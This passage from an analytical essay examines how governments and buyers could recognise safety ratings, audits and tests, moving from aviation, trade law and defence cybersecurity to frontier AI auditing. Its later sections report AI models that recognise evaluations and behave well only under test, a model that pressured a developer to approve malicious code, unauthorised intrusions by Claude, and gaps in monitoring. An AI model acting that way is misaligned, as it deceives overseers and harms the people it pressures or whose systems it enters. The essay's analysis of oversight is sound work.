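The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the FAA removes countries from its list when their airlines stop serving the United States and their authorities have little contact with the agency. Suppose the FAA rated 30 countries and failed 20. If 19 of those 20 then dropped off the list, the pass rate would rise from 33% to 91% without any country improving.

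Individual countries provide better evidence. In April 2019 the FAA recorded 58 findings against Malaysia's aviation authority, on matters such as staff training and inspection procedures. Malaysia had resolved 25 by July, and the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 that November. Malaysia then rewrote its safety directives, raised pay and added 198 staff. When the FAA returned in December 2021, it made 29 new findings, but none of the 33 left over from 2019 had recurred. Malaysia regained Category 1 in October 2022, according to ICAO's *The Restoration of Malaysia's Air Safety Rating to Category 1* (2022), which Malaysia itself presented. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Mexico lost Category 1 in May 2021 and regained it about two years later.

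Bangladesh and the authority shared by six Eastern Caribbean states have been slower to recover. Both were still in Category 2 in April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

Malaysia's experience suggests that a rating can get a government to hire inspectors and rewrite rules, at least when the country has airlines that want to grow in the US market and the government has a list of specific faults to fix. The effect on passenger safety is harder to establish. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must explain much of that improvement.

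### Peru's sardines

In 1989 the European Community reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly around Europe and North Africa. Peru cans a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN food standards body, allowed companies to sell other species as sardines if the label distinguished them, for example as "Peruvian sardines". Peru challenged the European rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won in 2002 (EC–Sardines).

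It relied on Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The article requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The WTO's Appellate Body first held that the European rule was a technical regulation, because it was compulsory and specified what a tin with that name could contain. The Codex standard was relevant because it covered the same products, even though it was voluntary and whether or not every Codex country had agreed to it. The Appellate Body also found that Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its rule, since the two contradicted each other.

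Europe could still rely on the exception if the Codex standard could not achieve its aims, which it said were to prevent consumers from being misled and to keep competition fair. The Appellate Body ruled that Peru had to prove that the standard could achieve these aims, and found that Peru had done so. There was no proof that consumers in most European countries had always taken "sardines" to mean only the European fish, so a label such as "Peruvian sardines" would not deceive them. In 2003 Europe agreed to let companies sell the Peruvian fish as sardines if they added its scientific name.

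### Could an ISO standard for AI be used the same way?

If ISO published a test for AI in medical scanners and a country required imported scanners to pass its own conflicting test, the exporter's government could use Peru's argument, because a scanner is a product and the requirement is compulsory.

The argument would be weaker for ISO/IEC 42001. The agreement covers product characteristics and related production methods, while ISO/IEC 42001 describes how to manage a company. A government could also argue that the standard is ineffective for the government's purpose. For example, a standard that lets each company choose its own objectives will not ensure that scanners miss no more than 2% of tumours. A chatbot sold over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no rule as strong as Article 2.4. Trager and colleagues think trade law applies to AI, but acknowledge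 that this is debatable.

A successful case might not make AI safer either. Article 2.4 applies only to governments that regulate, so a country with no AI law does not break it. Peru used it to remove a restriction, and an AI exporter would probably use it against a country whose rules were stricter than ISO's. The agreement also presumes that a rule based on an international standard is not an unnecessary barrier to trade. This gives a cautious government a reason to copy ISO's standard and go no further, which would spread the standard widely but discourage anyone from exceeding it.

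Enforcement has also become less certain since Peru's victory. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing, unless both sides have agreed on another way to settle appeals.

### What the EU AI Act gives to those who follow standards

The EU AI Act gives some voluntary standards legal weight directly. Under Article 40, if a high-risk AI system meets a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a standard has this effect only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

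A company that sells software for sorting job applications may ignore the harmonised standard, but it must then show that its own method satisfies the Act. If it follows the standard, the software is presumed to comply, and a regulator that doubts this has to find evidence of a fault. Following the standard saves legal work and gives some certainty, so most companies will probably do so even though the law does not require it. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, so a certificate may impress the company's customers but does not bring this presumption.

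The presumption is useful only if the standards exist, and they were late. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as the job-application software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. One reason was to give companies access to the standards before the requirements took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Companies relied on these voluntary standards so much that their late arrival contributed to the law's delay. The amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

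The code of practice for general-purpose AI has a weaker effect. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but following it creates no presumption that they do. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

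Despite the delay, the Commission's AI Office still gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Commission can now fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $14 billion in revenue, 3% is $420 million. The Commission says it may take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. This gives developers a good reason to sign, though it comes mostly from the law behind the code.

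### Credit under US state laws

Some US states give companies legal credit for following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation if it also followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect.

A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The fine for a violation that a company can't correct is at most $200,000.

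That limits how much the defence is worth. If a company had a 5% chance each year of a $200,000 fine, the defence would save it an expected $10,000 a year, which would pay for very little risk management. A defence against lawsuits could be worth far more. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, a defence against certain claims after a data breach.

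The NIST AI framework also has no pass mark, so a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help a company persuade the court that it complied, even if a foreign certifier issued it. But a company might be tempted to produce documents for a future judge while changing little about its AI.

### Government tests of frontier models

CAISI, NIST's model evaluation centre, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, building on earlier ones that it had renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with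 some safeguards removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

The agreements give American officials access to the models but do not require any other country to accept those officials' findings. The British government's AI Security Institute does its own testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, considerably more than CAISI has, and that governments increasingly run evaluations independently, often on the risks that matter most to them.

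No government appears to accept another government's test of a frontier model in place of its own, and most do not require such a test.

The closest thing to cooperation is the joint testing by the international network of AI institutes, now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of the network's ten members in three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. The United States did not take part in that exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

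Joint exercises could still move countries toward recognition by helping institutes agree on how to test. The OECD could ask countries to accept foreign chemical studies because it had first written detailed methods for conducting them. AI has no equivalent methods, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that evaluation methods vary so much that the evidence is hard for others to verify or reproduce. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a foreign government can hardly rely on a classified American test that it is not allowed to read.

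Developers would welcome fewer tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they will not want to wait through many rounds of testing that produce the same evidence. The delay matters more to them than the cost. If five governments tested a model one after another, and each took 30 days, the model would be released five months late, which is longer than some models remain the best available.

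But repeated tests also catch mistakes. If one institute has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous capability, two working independently have a 91% chance. If the second institute accepts the first one's result, the chance stays at 70%. Governments could keep much of this benefit by testing at the same time, each concentrating on different dangers, and sharing the results. Repeating a chemical study by the same method adds much less, so the OECD system gives up little safety for its savings.

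### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues propose extending the aviation model to AI. Countries would set up an International AI Organization to certify each country's regulation rather than individual companies or models. Inspectors would check whether a country had adopted the international rules for civilian AI and could enforce them. The rules might require licences for training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

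Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. To make these threats credible, the organisation could certify a country only if its law included the trade restrictions. Punishing a violator would then be the default, so governments would need political will to avoid it rather than, as is usual, to impose it.

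National regulators would continue to inspect companies in their own countries, so an international inspector would be less likely to carry a developer's secrets to a rival country. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the organisation to inspect for them.

Besides aviation, the proposal draws on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

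They also admit several difficulties. Software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. The United States and China have conflicting interests, and either might use the organisation to learn about the other's companies. Some standards might themselves reveal how to build better models. If a country with a large market left, others could follow until the agreement collapsed. A small group of friendly countries could start sooner and trust one another more, but countries outside it would have less reason to respect its rules.

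*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests similar import restrictions, but warns that countries may avoid high-stakes agreements for fear that others will secretly cheat. Visiting inspectors can see much less of a secret training run than of aviation oversight, where they can examine an authority's records and watch it inspect an airline.

Tracing AI through a supply chain would be harder still. A factory in Vietnam might use an uncertified model to design a shirt, schedule its machines or write a single email to a supplier. A rule covering all three uses would be almost impossible to enforce, and one covering only products that contain AI would miss most uses. Neither rule would stop someone from downloading an open-weight model.

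The most serious problem is that countries might not refuse the trade. The FAA could downgrade Malaysia with little disruption because Americans had plenty of other airlines. If the organisation withdrew certification from the United States, its members would have to give up many of the best models and the goods made with them. A country that had built its hospitals and banks around those models would look for a reason to certify the United States again, whether or not its regulation had improved. The proposal would therefore put the most pressure on small countries that need foreign markets, and the least on the two countries that train most of the frontier models.

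## Proof of compliance

Lenders, buyers, insurers, and governments that accept foreign certificates rarely watch a company follow a safety standard. They rely on evidence, which is usually one of four kinds. In a self-attestation, the company states that it complies. In a third-party audit, outsiders examine its records and practices. Direct testing measures the product, and monitoring after approval tracks what the product does in use.

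| | What it can show | Main cost | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | What the company will state on the record | Staff time | Claim protections it does not have |
| Third-party audit | Whether records and practices met the standard when the auditors looked | Fees and preparation | Choose a lenient auditor, or tidy up for the visit |
| Direct testing | How one version behaves under test conditions | Skilled testers with access to the product | Build the product to do well on the test |
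| Monitoring after approval | What goes wrong in real use | Continuous logging and review | Leave some activity out of the logs |

### Defence suppliers that graded themselves

Since the end of 2017, the US Defense Department has required suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. For years it mostly relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. In 2023 the department's inspector general summarised five audits and reported that contracting officials had no adequate process for checking whether suppliers complied.

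From late 2020, suppliers had to give the department a score. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it misses, so the lowest possible score is −203. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, in which only 13% reported a score of 70 or more.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside assessment. At level 1, companies with less sensitive information check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements. Most suppliers at this level must hire an authorised assessor every three years, and a senior official must affirm each year that the company still complies. A supplier with 88 points can get conditional level 2 status, but must fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. At level 3, government assessors check 24 further requirements.

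The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the rule's timetable, the second started on 10 November 2026, when outside certification became the normal requirement for new level 2 contracts. The department plans to apply the programme in full from November 2028.

The department estimated that a small company would spend about $37,000 over three years assessing itself at level 2, or $105,000 with an outside assessor. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves. The department expected about 77,000 companies to need outside certification, but the programme began with only around 100 authorised assessment firms. To assess all of those companies within three years, each firm would have to complete more than 250 assessments a year, which may make the assessments less thorough.

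### Liability for a false statement

Self-attestation works better when lying is expensive. The US False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. Violators owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. A supplier whose lie cost the government $2 million over 24 invoices would owe $6 million plus $0.3 million to $0.7 million in penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so executives cannot protect themselves by choosing not to check whether a claim is true.

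Employees can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. This greatly improves detection, because the people most likely to know that a score is false have a reason to report it.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case.

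In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a falsehood violates the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. Continuing to pay a supplier known to be breaking a rule is strong evidence that the rule was not material. A government buyer that never enforces its own condition therefore makes it harder to penalize suppliers who lie about meeting it.

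A vague condition creates a similar problem. A company's claim to use multi-factor authentication on every server is either true or false, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a company had not made the "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy that GSA's AI clause requires. They would have a better case against a contractor that knew its model's guardrails had become much weaker but told the agency they had not. The Act also protects only government money, so private insurers and customers have to rely on their contracts, as Travelers did when it sued over a false answer about authentication.

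### A certificate three weeks before a fire

In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA awarded the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, including health and safety. A local firm had inspected the factory for RINA. About three weeks later, on 11 September, the factory caught fire. More than 250 people died, many trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

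A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but a factory's exits have to work whatever the cause. RINA has denied responsibility.

The certificate had commercial value because foreign clothing brands wanted evidence that their suppliers treated workers properly. In such schemes, the factory pays the certifier and needs a pass to win orders, while the brand needs a certificate on file. A manager who knows when the inspectors are coming can unlock the doors just for that day. The workers have the most to lose from a bad audit, but they neither choose the auditor nor see the report. RINA was accredited for SA8000, so another body had already checked its competence.

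### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many paid less than proper measurements would have cost.

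With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. In one group, nothing changed. In the other, they made several changes at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which they called back-checks.
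4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The researchers also took their own measurements in the unchanged group to check its auditors' reports. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. About 93 of every 100 factories had a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit, so a factory with a clean report was more likely than not to be breaking the law.

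Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly 28%. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, as they had the most reason to fear the regulator once it knew the truth.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if no one had checked whether auditors were inventing their readings. The result also depended on a regulator willing to act. In a later experiment, the same four researchers roughly doubled the regulator's inspections of some factories and found little effect on average pollution. The extra inspections mostly turned up moderate violations, which the regulator seldom punished. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in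 2015.

### Tests that a product can recognise

Testing avoids some of the problems of auditing because the tester can measure the product directly. But companies can cheat on tests too. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015.

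An AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, even if nobody intended it to. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or a temptation that seems too convenient. If training rewarded the model for behaving well in similar scenarios, it may have learned to behave well when those clues are present.

Suppose an AI agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate will be about 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing the results with records of real use.

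Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. This already makes test results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. A certificate based on the improved results would be much stronger evidence of safety if the cause was training.

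Testers also need time and access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement and had ten business days of access for its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary.

Even with full access, a tester may run out of useful tests. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

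### After the certificate

Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, if it covers everything important. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) that was part of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and an inspector who had confirmed that the filter existed could easily have missed it too.

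Anthropic's search for the incidents in which Claude entered outside systems shows how much material there can be to review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering files to share with METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and the company found no other incident as severe.

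If people had spent five minutes on each flagged transcript, the review would have taken more than 400 working years. Companies will therefore have to use AI for most monitoring, and a model may overlook the same things as the model it checks. An outside auditor could test the process by secretly adding known violations to the logs and counting how many the reviewer finds. Preparing for outside scrutiny may also reveal problems, as in the fourth incident, when Anthropic found the missing files because it was preparing to show them to someone else.

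Updates can also make a certificate out of date. If a developer changes its model every month and a certificate lasts a year, the certified version may be in use for only the first month. Quarterly testing, as under AIUC-1, shortens the time an untested version is in use but does not eliminate it. The developer can also change the model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model itself. For example, a chatbot that was safe when it could only answer questions may be dangerous once it can send payments.

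*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse or lose status when those conditions change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Small changes can add up to a large one, but auditors could never keep up if every small change triggered an audit.

### Four levels of assurance

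Miles Brundage of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, led the work on that paper. Its contributors include people at organisations that test or insure AI, which would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level does not mean the company is safe, because a thorough audit may find that it is dangerous.

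| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its normal interface, and limited internal information | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
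| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It considers AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.01% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reported in February. Developers have more reason to worry about revealing trade secrets to outsiders. The paper suggests letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, as buyers often do when they inspect a company before a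 merger.

The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a stronger internal model with fewer restrictions. It may secure its customer interface but store the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Even safe components can be dangerous together, as when software splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

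The paper also recommends that auditors have no direct financial stake in the developers they assess, and that someone other than the developer be required to pay for AAL-3 audits. The Gujarat method could work here. Ten developers could each pay $1 million into a pool that assigned their auditors at random. Another $2 million would pay for second teams to repeat two of the ten audits without seeing the first results.

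This would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get nearly the same answer, but two careful AI auditors may disagree because one was better at finding out what a model can do. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and rotating them would show each developer's secrets to more people.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR published it on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

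Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

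The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion and compare what it told the public with what it had written privately. But they largely had to trust the company's account of its tests and logs, and they probably would not have known if it had left out a bad result. In an AAL-1 audit, they would have done some of their own testing.

An insurer might reasonably treat "low risk" as a pass, but this conclusion could soon be out of date. If the models were safe mainly because of what they could not do, a more capable model would need a new argument that it is safe.

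Access has varied between reviews. For an earlier review, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR evaluators nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The October review was done under an earlier arrangement without that access.

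In November METR published a review based on much fuller access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private reports differed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version described a factor above two as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

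Readers still could not check most of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means a gatekeeper has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR could at least disclose that material was missing and describe its subject in general terms.

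OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI granted this access voluntarily and could offer less next time. If a customer or insurer required a stated level of access, OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw that access.

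### Who would demand an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. Governments could specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the auditors' qualifications. The paper describes this as a middle course between doing nothing and requiring audits of every developer. It says this is unlikely to be enough, because some developers do not sell to governments and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling products.

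It gives insurers a narrower role, mainly covering the operational risks of businesses that use AI. A business that knew its policy excluded AI would have more reason to prefer an audited model, which would put pressure on the developer. The paper therefore recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, and that they require developers selling to government to have explicit AI cover. It argues that insurance is less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

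Demand could also grow too fast. If every large buyer asked for an AAL-2 audit next year, too few people could do the audits well, and companies would hire whoever was available. The paper suggests tracking how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality before setting requirements. It also proposes a body to inspect the auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

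### Paperwork and safety

Requiring companies to prove compliance may only improve their paperwork. A gatekeeper wants something it can file, an auditor wants to be hired again, and a company wants to pass as cheaply as possible. Well-written documents can satisfy all three even if the product is dangerous. Preparing them also takes time from people who could be making the product safer. A team of 20 safety engineers that spends a quarter of its time preparing evidence loses the equivalent of five engineers' work.

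The objection is especially strong for frontier AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing safety. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them, so an auditor can follow every procedure correctly and still certify something that nobody knows how to measure.

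The best evidence that compliance reports can be made more reliable comes from Gujarat, where factories had been producing false paperwork for years. Researchers kept the same pollution limits and kind of report, but changed who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work. The reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

The same can be true of the company in the earlier example, which could fake compliance for $2 million or actually comply for $10 million. If the buyer caught it faking, it had a 60% chance of losing its $50 million contract. With a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss was $3 million, so faking cost an expected $5 million in total. If back-checks raised the chance of detection above about 27%, complying would cost less than faking. At 40%, for example, the expected cost of faking would be $14 million.

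This reply works only where someone can check the answer, as the engineers in Gujarat could with their instruments. In AI, an outsider can already check whether a developer protects its weights, reports incidents on time, runs the version that was tested and gives evaluators the access it promised. Gatekeepers can reasonably refuse companies that fail on these points. Nobody can yet check this way whether a highly capable model would behave well in a situation that appeared unmonitored. On that question, a gatekeeper would learn more from the developer's evidence and outside experts' disagreements about it than from a certificate.
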